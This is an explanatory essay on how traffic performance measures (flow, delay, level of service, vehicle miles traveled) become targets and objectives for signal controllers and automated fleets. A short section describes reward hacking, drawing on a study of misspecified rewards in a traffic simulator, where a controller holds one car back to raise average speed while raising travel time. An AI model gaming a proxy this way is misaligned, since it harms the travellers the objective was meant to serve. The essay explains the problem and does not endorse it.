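# Choosing objectives for automated fleets: lessons from traffic performance measures

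## What a network objective is and who acts on it

A network objective is the quantity that the people or machines running a shared system try to maximize or minimize. On a road network, it could be drivers' total travel time or the number of vehicles that get through a junction in an hour. Traffic engineers have been choosing such quantities for more than seventy years. For most of that time, people acted on them by widening roads and retiming signals. Software now acts on them too, by timing signals, suggesting routes to drivers and sending driverless taxis to passengers. Its designers have to specify which quantity it should improve.

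Infrastructure is shared, as the term is used here, when one user's gain can delay another. A green light for the main road holds up traffic on the side street, and a car that joins a busy motorway makes the cars behind it brake. *Traffic Data Applications*, a guide from the US Federal Highway Administration, describes a less obvious case, in which a dedicated right-turn lane usually helps motor traffic through a junction but may lengthen the time pedestrians need to cross. An extra driver on an empty road at night delays no one, but the conflict grows as the network fills.

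### Means of control

Whoever sets a traffic signal at a junction can change how long each approach has a green light, the order in which the approaches go and how the cycle is timed relative to the next junction, but cannot control how many vehicles arrive. Ramp meters are signals on the slip roads leading to a motorway that control the rate at which vehicles enter. They keep the motorway moving by making some drivers wait on the ramp. Static meters use records of past demand, while dynamic ones adjust to current traffic detected by sensors.

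Route guidance advises drivers on which roads to take, but they can ignore it. It reaches them through websites and apps before they leave, satellite navigation on the way, and message signs at the roadside. Dispatch gives a taxi or robotaxi company more control, though only over its own fleet. The company decides which vehicle answers which request and where the empty ones wait, and with robotaxis it can also fix the route.

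In the United States, different organizations often control these means. A city may time the signals while the state meters the ramps and private companies run the navigation apps and the fleets. Any one of them can improve its own performance measure by moving traffic onto someone else's part of the network.

### Flow, density, speed and delay

Flow is the number of vehicles that pass a point in a given time. Density is the number of vehicles on a given length of road. For traffic that no signal or junction interrupts, the University of Idaho's *Speed-Flow-Density Relationship* links the two through speed:

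flow = density × speed, or q = k × v

Free-flow speed is the speed of traffic when other vehicles do not slow it down. If ten cars are spread along a single one-mile lane at a free-flow speed of 60 miles per hour (mph), the density is 10 cars per mile, the flow is 600 cars per hour, and each car covers the mile in one minute. If sixty cars travel along the same mile at 10 mph, the flow is still 600 cars per hour, but each car takes six minutes. A roadside counter would record the same flow in both cases. Flow falls towards zero both on a nearly empty road and in a solid jam, so an engineer cannot tell from a low count alone which has occurred.

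Delay measures the lost time that the counter misses. The Federal Highway Administration defines it as the additional time a journey takes relative to free-flow conditions, which is five minutes for each of the sixty crawling cars. Other baselines are possible. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Performance Management Measures*, the US rules on how states report road performance, use a more lenient one for what they call excessive delay. They count only the time beyond what the journey would take at 20 mph or 60 per cent of the posted speed limit, whichever is greater. With a limit of 60 mph, the threshold is 36 mph, or 100 seconds for the mile, so each crawling car has an excessive delay of 4 minutes 20 seconds. A car that covers the mile at 40 mph is delayed by half a minute relative to free flow but has no excessive delay under the federal rule.

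### One number in three roles

Suppose drivers at a junction lose an average of 50 seconds each. If the city publishes that figure, it is a performance measure, a number that describes how well the junction works. Engineers may convert it into a grade, such as level of service, which rates driving conditions from A to F. If the council requires an average of 40 seconds by the end of next year, 40 seconds is a target. If the city installs a signal controller that keeps recalculating green times to minimize average delay, average delay has become an objective.

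A measure by itself doesn't require anyone to act. A target gives people a reason to change the figure, but much of that reason goes away once they reach 40 seconds. A controller given an objective has no such stopping point. It will choose 39 seconds over 40 and 38 over 39, however much longer someone on the side street has to wait, unless its designers included that wait in the calculation.

US law puts delay in the first two roles. The Code of Federal Regulations defines a metric as a raw indicator and a measure as an expression based on a metric that agencies use to set targets. For flights, the gap between scheduled and actual arrival is a metric and the percentage of flights on time is a measure. One measure for roads is annual hours of excessive delay per resident, which applies to urban areas of more than 200,000 people that have, or have had, trouble meeting federal air-quality standards.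 State transport departments and metropolitan planning organisations (regional bodies that plan transport for an urban area) must agree on one two-year and one four-year target for each such area. The delay rules do not specify what a signal controller should minimise, but an agency with a delay target has an obvious reason to buy controllers that minimise delay on the roads where the target applies, so delay can take on the third role as well.

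Engineers do not all use the word "objective" in the same way. *Traffic Signal Program Handbook* (Balke, Sunkari and colleagues, 2023) lists twelve "objectives" for a signal programme, most of them aims stated in words, such as smooth flow, high throughput, short queues, and comfort and convenience for pedestrians and cyclists. Several of these compete for the same green time, and a computer can trade one against another only after someone has expressed each as a number.

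### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Pedestrian comfort has no natural unit. An engineer who wants a controller to account for it might use the average wait at the crossing as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal people care about. Some proxies are much closer to the goal than others. The National Academies' *A Framework for Connecting Transportation to Societal Outcomes* (2025) separates several levels, which it illustrates with cycling. Money for bicycle infrastructure is an input, miles of protected lane are an output, a shift of trips towards cycling and walking is a transport outcome, and better health is a societal outcome. An agency can find its spending in its own budget, but that figure reveals little about anyone's health. The committee argues that people too often develop transport indicators in isolation, without tracing how they connect to societal outcomes.

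*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses traffic to illustrate three ways a proxy can differ from the true goal. In misweighting, the proxy includes the right quantities but weights them wrongly. The true goal might combine short commutes with gentle acceleration, which reduces emissions, while the proxy gives acceleration too little weight. In an error of scope, the proxy covers only part of the area that matters. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways, for example, may push congestion onto local streets. In an ontological error, the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea. Congestion, for instance, could mean long commutes or low average speeds, which look interchangeable.

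Maximising average speed can make the average journey longer. Suppose ten cars each have a mile to go. In one arrangement, all ten drive at 40 mph and arrive after 1.5 minutes. In the other, a controller holds one car back so that nine can drive at 60 mph, while the tenth averages 6 mph and takes ten minutes. The second arrangement raises the average speed from 40 to 54.6 mph, but it also raises the average travel time from 1.5 to 1.9 minutes. A controller that maximises average speed will therefore hold the tenth car back, while one that minimises average travel time will not. The result also depends on how the engineer calculates average speed. The Federal Highway Administration's data tool for air-quality analysis uses a harmonic average, which here means total distance divided by total time. By that measure, the second arrangement averages about 32 mph, which is slower than the first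 arrangement's 40 mph.

The Code of Federal Regulations limits the federal delay measure to mainline highways and expressly excludes ramps, so the total omits the time drivers spend waiting at ramp meters. A ramp meter could therefore lower the official figure partly by moving delay from the highway to the ramp, whether or not any agency has taken advantage of this.

A proxy can also be sound when an agency chooses it and become unreliable later. The British economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in monetary policy at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had begun to guide policy by measures of the money supply, and each country chose the measure that had shown the steadiest relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen.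 Under Goodhart's law, as Goodhart (2006) words it, a pattern that has held in past data "will tend to collapse" once somebody relies on it for control. The more familiar version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Strathern's wording is stronger than Goodhart's, but neither is a theorem. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls his remark a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. The two mechanisms he describes are more useful. The people under control change their behaviour to meet the target, and the authorities, who want to show that they have succeeded, may adjust their own conduct or ignore manipulation they notice. A road agency that sets its own delay target and also reports the result may be tempted to act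 as those authorities do.

Such behaviour is usually called gaming when people or organisations improve a measure without improving what it stands for. The equivalent in a learning system is reward hacking, where the system scores well on its proxy but does badly on the true goal. Reward hacking requires no intent to deceive. The controller that held back the tenth car, for example, did what its objective specified.

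### Controllers that learn by trial

Reinforcement learning is a way to build a controller without writing out its rules by hand. The controller is a policy, meaning a rule that picks an action in each situation, and its designers supply a reward, a number that scores the results. The policy learns by trial and error, as an algorithm adjusts it to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Training usually happens in a simulator because thousands of bad guesses would be dangerous on a real motorway. Pan and colleagues used a simulator called Flow, where most cars follow a standard model of human driving in which they go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car in front. The policy controls the few automated cars. For each one, it receives the positions and speeds of that car and the cars immediately ahead and behind, and it returns an acceleration. The researchers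 trained each policy on a proxy reward and then scored it on the true reward. They could do this because they had written down both, whereas a city often has only the proxy.

### The parts of an objective

An objective for a network contains several separate decisions, whether people or software will act on it. The federal delay measure is a convenient specimen because the Code of Federal Regulations spells most of them out. For every stretch of highway, in every quarter-hour of the weekday peaks, state agencies work out how much longer than the threshold time the traffic took. They then calculate:

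annual hours per resident = (sum of delay × vehicles × people per vehicle) ÷ population

On the crawling mile described earlier, 150 cars pass in a quarter of an hour, and each loses 260 seconds against the threshold. At 1.5 people per car, a figure chosen only for illustration, they add about 16 person-hours of delay to the sum.

| Part of the objective | What someone has to decide | The federal delay measure |
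|---|---|---|
| Thing counted | Time, distance, vehicles or access to places | Time lost on mainline highways of the National Highway System |
| Baseline | What counts as no loss | Travel at 20 mph or 60 per cent of the speed limit, whichever is greater |
| Counting rule | Which hours, places and events enter | Weekday peaks; at most 900 seconds per stretch in each quarter-hour; road closures optional |
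| Sum over vehicles | How many separate delays become one number | Plain addition, then division by the area's population |
| Weights on people | Whose time counts for how much | The same for every person-hour, with an average occupancy for vehicles |
| Optimiser | Who or what acts on the number | State transport departments and metropolitan planning organisations |
| Means of correction | Who can change course, and when | New targets every four years; states may adjust the four-year target at the midpoint |

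Some of these entries affect the result even though they look like bookkeeping. Because of the 900-second limit, a stretch where traffic runs twenty minutes over the threshold counts as only fifteen minutes over. Dividing by population means that an urban area can improve its figure without any road getting faster, if it gains residents who stay off the highways at rush hour. Simple addition has the widest consequences for individual travellers, because it counts a one-minute loss for each of fifteen people the same as a fifteen-minute loss for one person.

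## How driver delay became a letter grade and then a target

Level of service (LOS) is one of the oldest and most widely used measures of road performance in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Evolving Use of Level of Service Metrics in Transportation Analysis*. Engineers introduced it in 1965 to describe how traffic was moving. State and local agencies later began to require particular letter grades, which turned the measure into a target, although no single body decided that this should happen.

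### From three capacities to six grades

The grades come from the *Highway Capacity Manual*, the handbook US engineers use to estimate how much traffic a road can carry. Its first edition was largely the work of O.K. Normann, an engineer at the federal Bureau of Public Roads. Kittelson's *Historical Overview of the Committee on Highway Capacity and Quality of Service* describes how Normann estimated the capacity of four-lane highways when hardly any of them were ever full. He put a recorder at each end of a short stretch of road, timed vehicles past both and compared the speeds of successive cars. The closer together the cars were, the more alike their speeds became, and his limit was the gap at which the difference disappeared. That gap was about two seconds at about 35 mph, or 1,800 vehicles an hour in each lane. At higher or lower speeds, drivers left longer gaps.

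A road carries the most traffic at a speed that drivers on an open highway would find slow, so engineers had to decide how much crowding to accept when designing one. The 1950 manual defined three capacities. Basic capacity was the most cars that could pass in an hour under nearly ideal conditions, and possible capacity was the most that could pass under the road's actual conditions. Practical capacity was the most that could pass before traffic became so dense that drivers suffered "unreasonable delay, hazard, or restriction" in manoeuvring. An observer can check possible capacity by counting cars on a busy road, but practical capacity depends on a judgement about what is unreasonable.

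Normann chaired the committee behind the manual, and many of its members came to think that capacity should have only one meaning, with a separate term for the quality of driving. Early in 1963 the committee voted to put level of service into the next edition, without agreeing on how it would work. That summer the Bureau gave Normann five full-time staff to draft the manual, and this task force set the boundaries between the grades. E stood for the old possible capacity, C for the old practical capacity, and B for the practical capacity that drivers could expect in rural areas. D marked the heaviest traffic that roads were sustaining day after day, and in defining it the task force particularly had in mind Karl Moskowitz's observations of California freeways. The task force added A because Charles Noble, chief engineer of the New Jersey Turnpike, said that he was designing toll roads and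 wanted to offer something better than practical capacity. F was an afterthought that covered all conditions after the flow had broken down.

The committee debated the scheme so earnestly that Howard Hanna, one of the five, joked that its members seemed to think the levels dated from the Creation. The committee accepted the scheme that winter.

The task force meant E for a road carrying as much traffic as it can, though the letter sounds close to failure because the grades resemble school marks. An agency that insists on C or D is requiring spare capacity at the busiest time of day, and somebody has to pay for the land and concrete. The steps between grades are uneven because they came from a physical limit, a judgement about what is reasonable, one state's freeways and one toll road's customers. Kittelson mentions no survey of drivers behind any of them, and records that in the years after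 1965 critics often called the underlying measures inappropriate or unreliable guides to driver satisfaction.

### How engineers work out a grade

The measure that determines the letter grade depends on the type of road. Engineers grade freeways (motorways) by traffic density, city streets by speed, and junctions with signals by delay, according to the National Academies' *Traffic Capacity Level of Service* (2025), a review of state practice.

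For a freeway, the analyst first converts the hourly traffic count into a flow of cars per lane. NCHRP's *Multilane Highway Segment Analysis Methodology*, from a US road-research programme, gives the manual's formula:

flow per lane = V ÷ (PHF × N × f)

V is the number of vehicles in the hour and N is the number of lanes. PHF, the peak-hour factor, is V divided by four times the count in the busiest quarter-hour, so dividing by it raises the flow to the rate in those fifteen minutes. f adjusts for trucks, which take up more room than cars. Dividing the result by speed gives density.

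Suppose 4,500 vehicles use three lanes in an hour, 1,250 of them in the busiest 15 minutes. The peak-hour factor is 4,500 ÷ (4 × 1,250), or 0.9. If one vehicle in ten is a truck and each truck counts as two cars, f is 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.91. The flow is then about 1,830 cars per lane per hour. At 60 mph, each mile of lane holds about 31 cars. At 40 mph it holds about 46, which is over the manual's limit of 45 for an ordinary stretch of freeway, so the grade is F.

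Density can distinguish between roads that carry the same number of vehicles an hour. In an example from Minnesota's transport department, which the National Academies reproduce, two neighbouring stretches of freeway each carry about 4,400 vehicles an hour. Traffic on one moves at 42 mph with 35 vehicles per mile in each lane, which earns an E, while traffic on the other moves at 30 mph with 49 vehicles per mile in each lane, which earns an F.

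The measure used at a signal is control delay, which the City of SeaTac's *Highway Capacity Manual 2010* defines as the increase in a vehicle's travel time due to the signal, averaged over all vehicles in a stated period such as the evening peak hour. The current delay bands below come from the Texas Department of Transportation's *Results and Measure of Effectiveness (MOEs)*, and the older ones come from *LOS Designation in the Highway Capacity Manual (1994)*. The descriptions come from the U.S. Department of Transportation and apply to roads in general.

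| Grade | General driving conditions | Average control delay at a signal, current bands | Average stopped time at a signal, 1994 bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Free flow at high speed | Up to 10 seconds | Up to 5 seconds |
| B | Reasonably free flow | Over 10 to 20 | Over 5 to 15 |
| C | Stable flow, but most drivers cannot freely choose their speed | Over 20 to 35 | Over 15 to 25 |
| D | Close to unstable flow | Over 35 to 55 | Over 25 to 40 |
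| E | Unstable flow, perhaps with short stoppages | Over 55 to 80 | Over 40 to 60 |
| F | Breakdown, stop-and-go | Over 80 | 60 or more |

The two sets of bands are not directly comparable. The 1994 bands were based only on the time a vehicle was stopped, whereas control delay also includes the time a driver loses slowing down and pulling away. The manual's committee has changed both the measure and the cut-offs, which is reasonable for a technical handbook, but it means the line between D and E reflects the committee's choices and shouldn't be treated as a fact about traffic.

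Under the current rules, a lane whose demand exceeds its capacity gets an F whatever its delay. But analysts grade a whole junction on average delay alone, so a junction can get a D even if one of its lanes gets an F. The 2010 edition's method for junctions with signals also doesn't account for traffic backing up from the next junction or queues that overflow a turning lane, as the County of Monterey notes in a summary.

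A small rise in delay changes a junction's grade only if it crosses the edge of a band. Suppose average delay rises by four seconds at two junctions. The first handles 1,000 vehicles an hour, and its delay goes from 52 to 56 seconds, so it drops from D to E. The second handles 4,000 vehicles an hour, and its delay goes from 40 to 44 seconds, so it remains a D. Each hour, drivers at the first junction lose about 1.1 extra vehicle-hours in total, while those at the second lose about 4.4. Delay at the second junction could rise by another eleven seconds without changing its grade. This does little harm in a descriptive table, but an agency that has promised to keep every junction at D or better will spend its money on the first junction, where drivers lost less time.

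### From the handbook to the planning desk

The *Highway Capacity Manual* explains how to calculate a grade. *A Policy on Geometric Design of Highways and Streets*, which engineers call the Green Book, recommends a grade to aim for on each type of road. The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials publishes the Green Book. The Federal Highway Administration adopted it as the design standard for the National Highway System, and some states adopted it for their own roads. The U.S. Department of Transportation acknowledges that some state and local officials mistook the recommended grades for a federal requirement.

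States also wrote grades into their own manuals. The National Academies count eleven state departments that chose D for urban or high-volume areas and eight that chose C for rural ones. But Missouri accepts an E on urban roads at peak times, and New Hampshire designs rural freeways for a B, even in the mountains. Montana Department of Transportation's *Level of Service Criteria* lists minimum grades by road type. Washington State requires local governments to include LOS standards for highways of statewide significance in their comprehensive plans. The design grade usually applies to forecast traffic, typically twenty years ahead in Missouri, so a road can fall short even if it meets the grade today.

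The grades affect private developers through traffic impact studies. A developer who wants to build homes or shops hires an engineer to estimate how many vehicle trips the project will generate, add them to the expected traffic at nearby junctions and recalculate the grades. If a grade falls too far, the developer has to offer a remedy. North Carolina uses these studies to propose changes that would restore the current grade. In Maryland, a developer must act if a junction or turning movement that would otherwise have been acceptable falls below D. In Arizona, if a road would be worse than C even without the project, the project must not lower the grade further, and a similar rule applies where the current grade is F. Taken literally, the rule for F restricts developers very little, because F has no upper limit on delay and a junction with two minutes of delay gets the same letter as one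 with four.

A developer whose bill depends on which side of a threshold the forecast falls on has a reason to look for favourable assumptions. Oregon's transport department told the National Academies that LOS is easy to manipulate, because small changes to the inputs can decide whether a project meets its target. In the freeway example, if the analyst assumes that the same number of cars will spread a little more evenly over the hour, the peak-hour factor rises from 0.9 to 0.95. Density at 40 mph then drops from 46 to 43 cars per mile of lane, and the grade improves from F to E.

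Newer assumptions give forecasters more room of this kind. The Oregon Department of Transportation's *Analysis Procedures Manual Version 2* (2025) notes that the current *Highway Capacity Manual* has adjustments for connected and automated vehicles, which may be able to follow one another more closely, so that more of them get through a green light. A forecaster who expects many of these vehicles can predict a better grade for the same junction.

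A reviewer therefore has to check the inputs as well as the letter grade, though none of this proves that developers' engineers routinely cheat. Litman (2023), in *Transportation Agencies*, goes further and calls the models behind such planning demonstrably inaccurate. He points to an article in which Kristina Currans and Kenneth Stahl ask whether traffic studies are "junk science" that courts should not admit.

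By 2016 so many people had asked the Federal Highway Administration about minimum grades that it answered them together in a one-page memo, *Level of Service on the National Highway System*. Mooney (2016), the acting director of program administration, wrote on 6 May that the agency had no regulation or policy requiring a minimum grade on the system and regarded the Green Book's values "as guidance only". Traffic forecasts were one factor to consider, alongside land use, local goals and the views of the people affected. Agencies could use a method other than the *Highway Capacity Manual* if it suited the project better.

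Mooney's memo corrected a misreading, but it expressly allowed states to keep setting grades in their design manuals. An engineer refusing a narrower street could still cite the state manual as the reason, though no longer honestly cite the federal government.

### What happens when agencies build to the grade

Suppose a junction is forecast to get an E and the standard is D. The engineer can first adjust the signal timing, which is cheap. If that isn't enough, the obvious remedy is another lane, because more vehicles can then pass on each green light. In Illinois, if ordinary improvements would still leave a junction at E or F in the design year, the state transport department may build an interchange, with one road passing over the other. Engineers can calculate the road needed for a chosen grade as easily as the grade of a given road, and the Transportation Research Board's *Highway Capacity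 Manual* (2010) includes worked problems on the number of lanes a freeway needs for a "target LOS".

The extra lane is there for the busiest part of the day. About three-quarters of the state agencies that answered the National Academies' survey use the peak hour in traffic impact studies, and about two-thirds use it in designing roads. Ohio's transport department has begun to question the cost. It commissioned *Re-Examining Level of Service as a Measure of Effectiveness for Roadway Improvements* (Weiss, Buckmaster and Carbee, 2025) to look for alternatives that might lower construction costs and leave less pavement to maintain. The regional planning body for Minneapolis and St Paul reconsidered its use of LOS after it ran short of money to keep widening congested roads. These examples show how a poor grade leads to a wider junction, but not how many fewer lanes the United States would have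 built if it had used another measure.

A wider road can also create induced demand, which is the extra driving people do because a road has become quicker or easier to use. Some drivers return to the rush hour they used to avoid, and others switch from the bus or make trips they would once have skipped. Over several years, people may accept homes farther from work because the drive has become tolerable. Delay then rises again, and the junction can fail its standard again with more cars using it than before. The LOS calculation does not predict this, because the analyst enters the traffic volume at the start. Unless the forecast volume includes the new trips, the calculation assumes that a new lane attracts no traffic and can overstate how much the lane will reduce delay.

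Weiss and colleagues report that California, Colorado and Minnesota now focus on vehicle miles traveled (VMT) when they compare transport options, and rely on measures to offset the extra driving that road expansion may cause. This is good evidence that large road agencies expect expansion to increase driving and plan for it. It does not show how large the increase is, which presumably depends on how congested the road was and whether people have other ways to travel.

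The grade also works against infill, which means building on vacant or underused land inside a town. As traffic grows, delay at a signal rises slowly while there is spare green time, then steeply once queues no longer clear in a single cycle. Suppose a central junction averages 54 seconds of delay, and forty new flats nearby would raise that to 56. The junction would drop from D to E, and the developer may have to pay for a turning lane, even though earlier traffic caused most of the delay. Forty houses on the edge of town might put more cars on the road, each for several more miles, but raise delay at a quiet junction only from 15 seconds to 17. That junction would stay at B, so the houses would pass despite causing more driving.

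Those figures are invented, but the U.S. Department of Transportation reports that places trying to encourage infill have had the same difficulty and found the usual LOS standards unhelpful. It does not say how many projects developers dropped or moved. California considered the problem serious enough to change the measure it uses in environmental review.

The calculation hardly counts people outside cars. A bus with forty passengers adds one vehicle to the average, the same as a car with only a driver, and the vehicle grade leaves out people waiting to cross. If an engineer proposes turning a traffic lane into a cycle lane, the grade can therefore show the harm to drivers but not the benefit to cyclists. New Mexico's transport department recommends a capacity analysis before any such change, to confirm that the road will still function acceptably. According to Smart Growth America's *Feds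 get out of the way of communities that want to design*, officials often use LOS to block narrower lanes, cycle lanes and mid-block crossings. The group campaigns for such projects, so it may overstate how often this happens, but the analysis New Mexico recommends is one way an official could do it.

Since 2010 the manual has also included methods for grading streets for pedestrians, cyclists and transit passengers. Each group gets its own letter, and the manual doesn't combine the letters, so an agency still has to decide how much worse the drivers' grade may get for the sake of the others. Many agencies never reach that decision because they have no method for assessing walking, cycling or transit. In the National Academies survey, this was true of between 14 and 20 of the 40 agencies that answered the relevant question, depending on the type of street or path.

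Washington State found a different problem when it used the manual's method for walking and cycling. The calculation depends on how many people already use a route, and few people walk or cycle where the route is bad, so proposals to improve bad routes score poorly. The state's transport department switched to a measure called level of traffic stress, which rates how comfortable a route is for its users and depends less on such counts. The department told the National Academies that the change had led to more improvements for pedestrians and cyclists, though this is one agency's account of its own decision.

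### The argument over values

Eric Dumbaugh, Jeffrey Tumlin and Wesley Marshall made the best-known case against the grade in the August 2014 *ITE Journal*, the magazine of the Institute of Transportation Engineers. According to Streetsblog's summary, *Exposing the Deep-Seated Bias in Transportation Decision Making*, they argue that engineers present LOS as neutral data when it contains a choice about what streets are for. Announcing that a road has failed is, in their words, "a call to action" to move cars faster. They find two assumptions behind this call: that delay to vehicles holds back a region's economy, and that enough investment in roads and traffic management would eliminate congestion.

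Streetsblog, a news site that favours walking, cycling and transit, adds that the available data support neither assumption. That is a large claim, and the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it. Even if congestion costs a city money, the city cannot use a measure of vehicle delay alone to decide whether a safer crossing is worth ten seconds of drivers' time. Dumbaugh and colleagues, quoted by the design firm Perkins&Will, argue that engineers are using the wrong measures if the projects they recommend on the basis of those measures differ substantially from the ones the public wants. This is a sensible check on a measure but a weak rule for choosing one, because the public includes commuters who would like busy streets widened.

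Other engineers made similar complaints. SSTI's *Transportation engineers question the use of common practices and metrics* (2015) describes a dispute among members of the Institute after an incident in Springfield, Massachusetts, killed a seven-year-old and injured two other people. They argued over whether engineers had an ethical duty to provide a crosswalk there even if their customary practices and metrics suggested otherwise. In 2016 the Institute itself told the federal government that its proposed highway measures largely addressed "the experience of those in single occupancy vehicles", as Streetsblog's *Engineers to U.S. DOT* (2016) reported. The Institute accepted this focus for the short term because the available data had the same focus.

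The grade is still useful. A resident at a public meeting can understand that a junction will go from C to E without learning what control delay is. In Arizona, ramp meters turn on when a freeway reaches C or its speed drops below 50 mph. If that threshold is slightly wrong, drivers wait briefly on a ramp, and staff can correct it the next day. A wrong threshold in a design manual affects roads that last for decades. Much of the harm comes from using a number suited to easily corrected decisions to make long-lasting ones.

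The manual's committee left the choice of target to others but gave them a convenient tool for meeting it. *Highway Capacity Manual Overview*, an online text by a former committee member, points out that the manual does not establish a legal standard for design or construction. The committee also did not tell any state to choose D. But Noble wanted grade A as something to design for, and the 2010 manual's worked problems teach engineers to size a road for a chosen grade. According to the current edition, quoted in the National Academies' *Reliability and Quality of Service Evaluation Methods for Rural Highways* (2024), poor operating quality on two-lane highways usually leads to improvements or reconstruction long before demand reaches capacity.

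### What states still use it for

All 41 state transport departments (counting the District of Columbia's) that answered the National Academies' survey still use LOS in some form, though some also use other measures.

| Purpose | Agencies using LOS, out of 41 |
|---|---|
| Traffic engineering studies | 40 |
| Design of junctions or roads | 39 |
| Explaining impacts to the public | 34 |
| Congestion programmes or policies | 27 |
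| Environmental impact studies | 26 |
| Assessing land-use projects | 19 |
| Walking and cycling projects | 12 |
| Greenhouse gas or sustainability policies | 7 |

The high figure for design suggests that the 2016 memo changed the legal position more than it changed practice. Only ten agencies said that a state policy or law affected how they defined or used LOS, while 22 said there was none and seven were unsure. In most of these states, then, no statute requires LOS, and it persists because of manuals, software, training and the convenience of using the same measure as last year.

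To address weaknesses in the letter grades, twenty agencies now record how severe an F is, for example by how far the queue extends or how long it lasts. Minnesota divides F into five levels of density because an average for the whole road did not show problems in individual lanes. Weiss and colleagues recommend that Ohio study the two busiest hours instead of the morning and evening peaks, and report total delay and distance driven across an area whenever it simulates traffic in detail.

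Oregon has largely replaced the letter grade on state highways with the ratio of traffic volume to capacity. Its peak-hour targets range from 0.85 to 1.0 outside metropolitan areas, and from 0.99 to 1.1 in the Portland region, where the state accepts that demand may exceed what the road can carry. The ratio shows declines that a broad letter grade can miss, and Portland's higher limits leave more room for infill. But the ratio still measures vehicles against road space, so a full bus counts almost the same as a car with one person in it. California took on the harder reform of changing what the threshold measures.

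## Replacing delay with distance driven in California

In 2013 California passed Senate Bill 743 (SB 743), which removed drivers' delay from environmental reviews under the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA). Before approving a project, a city or county must work out whether it would significantly harm the environment and, if so, adopt any feasible measures to reduce the harm. Public bodies had long counted longer waits at traffic signals as environmental harm, so a block of flats beside a railway station could be found to harm the environment because it slowed cars down.

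The law called for criteria that would promote lower greenhouse gas emissions, transport networks that serve more than cars, and a mix of land uses. The Governor's Office of Planning and Research had to develop them, which took five years and more than 200 public meetings and other events, according to the City of Watsonville's *VMT Policy Adoption Staff Report*. The office chose vehicle miles traveled (VMT), and the state adopted the new rules in December 2018. San Jose had already switched that year, following Pasadena, San Francisco and Oakland, according to Streetsblog California's *San Jose Becomes Fourth California City to Adopt VMT as Metric* (2018). The rest of the state had until 1 July 2020 to switch.

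*SB 743 at 10*, from Caltrans, the state transport department, explains the choice by treating traffic itself as the pollutant. More driving means more crashes, noise, emissions, and dust from tyres and brakes. Dealing with each of these separately would be like treating asthma downwind of a smokestack without reducing the smoke. The state also uses this argument to address electric cars, which weaken the link between miles driven and carbon emissions but leave most of the other harms in place.

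A regional VMT total stays the same when traffic moves from one neighbourhood to another. That would be fine if climate were the only concern, but Caltrans says moving the traffic isn't good enough, because the second neighbourhood still gets the noise and the crashes. The total also counts a mile the same whether the car carries four people or is empty, as a robotaxi is between fares.

### Estimating miles nobody has driven yet

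An analyst cannot count the miles that the residents of an unbuilt house will drive, and has to forecast them from a travel survey, a computer model or commercial data on phone locations. The Governor's Office of Planning and Research's *Technical Advisory on Evaluating Transportation Impacts in CEQA* (2018) recommends dividing the result by the number of residents:

VMT per resident = (daily car trips × average trip length) ÷ residents

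The estimate of distance driven depends on which trips the analyst counts. Suppose someone drives ten miles from home to work, three miles on to a supermarket and eight miles home. A tour-based estimate includes all 21 miles. A trip-based estimate for housing usually includes only the trips that start or end at home, which total 18 miles. The office prefers tours but accepts either method, as long as the analyst uses the same one for the project and for the standard the project must meet. Comparing an 18-mile count with a 21-mile standard would make the project look better than it is. The analyst should also count the full length of each trip, even if most of it is in the next county.

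The recommended measure for offices is VMT per employee. For shops, it is the change in total VMT, because a new shop mostly redirects trips that people were already making. A supermarket in a neighbourhood that lacks one can reduce driving, while a very large store may increase it by drawing people past nearer shops.

The office suggests that new housing should generate at least 15 per cent less driving per resident than the existing average for the city or region. It based this number on the climate goal because state law sets targets for emissions but not for cycling or mixed land use. The California Air Resources Board had calculated that meeting the emissions targets would require driving per person to fall by 14.3 per cent for all vehicles, or 16.8 per cent for cars and light trucks. The office argues that a threshold tied to emissions also supports the law's other two aims, though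 it did not use them to set the level.

The target has since changed. The Board's 2022 plan calls for about 30 per cent less driving per person than in 2019, as the consultants' guide Fehr & Peers' *Q&A* (2026) notes. That figure covers existing homes as well as new ones, so it does not directly set a threshold for a single project. But if people in new homes drive only 15 per cent less, people in existing homes will have to cut their driving by more than 30 per cent to meet the target.

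### The flats and the houses again

The forty central flats and forty edge-of-town houses that illustrated the bias of level of service (LOS) are rated differently under VMT. Suppose, again using invented figures, that each development has 100 residents and that people in the region drive an average of 20 miles a day, which puts the threshold at 17 miles.

| | Forty flats in the centre | Forty houses on the edge |
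|---|---|---|
| Result under LOS | Falls from D to E, and the developer may have to pay for a turning lane | Stays at B |
| Driving per resident | 12 miles a day | 22 miles a day |
| Total driving | 1,200 miles a day | 2,200 miles a day |
| Result under VMT | Passes | Exceeds the threshold by 5 miles per resident, or 500 miles a day |

The flats pass even though they add 1,200 miles a day to the region's roads. Four hundred flats of the same kind would add 12,000 miles a day and also pass. If the state had required no increase in total VMT, almost any new housing would have failed, and the people who needed it would still have had to live somewhere. A per-person measure avoids this problem but doesn't limit total driving. A growing region could approve only developments that pass and still end up with more traffic and, unless cars became cleaner, more emissions.

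Many projects don't need the calculation, because the state suggests rules for screening out those unlikely to have a significant impact. A city can normally assume that a project has no significant impact if it is within half a mile of a major transit stop, is in an area where people already drive little, consists entirely of affordable homes on an infill site, or generates fewer than 110 car trips a day. The transit rule has exceptions, such as when a developer provides more parking than the city requires.

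The state based the figure of 110 on an existing CEQA exemption for some building extensions of up to 10,000 square feet. An office extension of that size generates about 110 to 124 trips, and the state reasoned that a new project with no more traffic than an exempt one could proceed too. The figure therefore has little to do with climate targets.

### Local practice since 2020

*SB 743 Frequently Asked Questions*, published by the same office under its newer name, the Governor's Office of Land Use and Climate Innovation, predicted that more than half of development could skip transport analysis and mitigation. Where a project still needed an analysis, using VMT would save 80 per cent of the cost and time. But in a survey of local governments reported in Caltrans' *The Role of Level of Service in Post-SB 743 California* (2024), 83 per cent still required developers to study LOS outside the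 environmental review, which the law allows. A developer may therefore have to pay for two studies, and the developer of the forty flats could still be billed for the turning lane.

| Combined cost to developers of LOS and VMT work, compared with before SB 743 | Share of local governments |
|---|---|
| Much higher | 26% |
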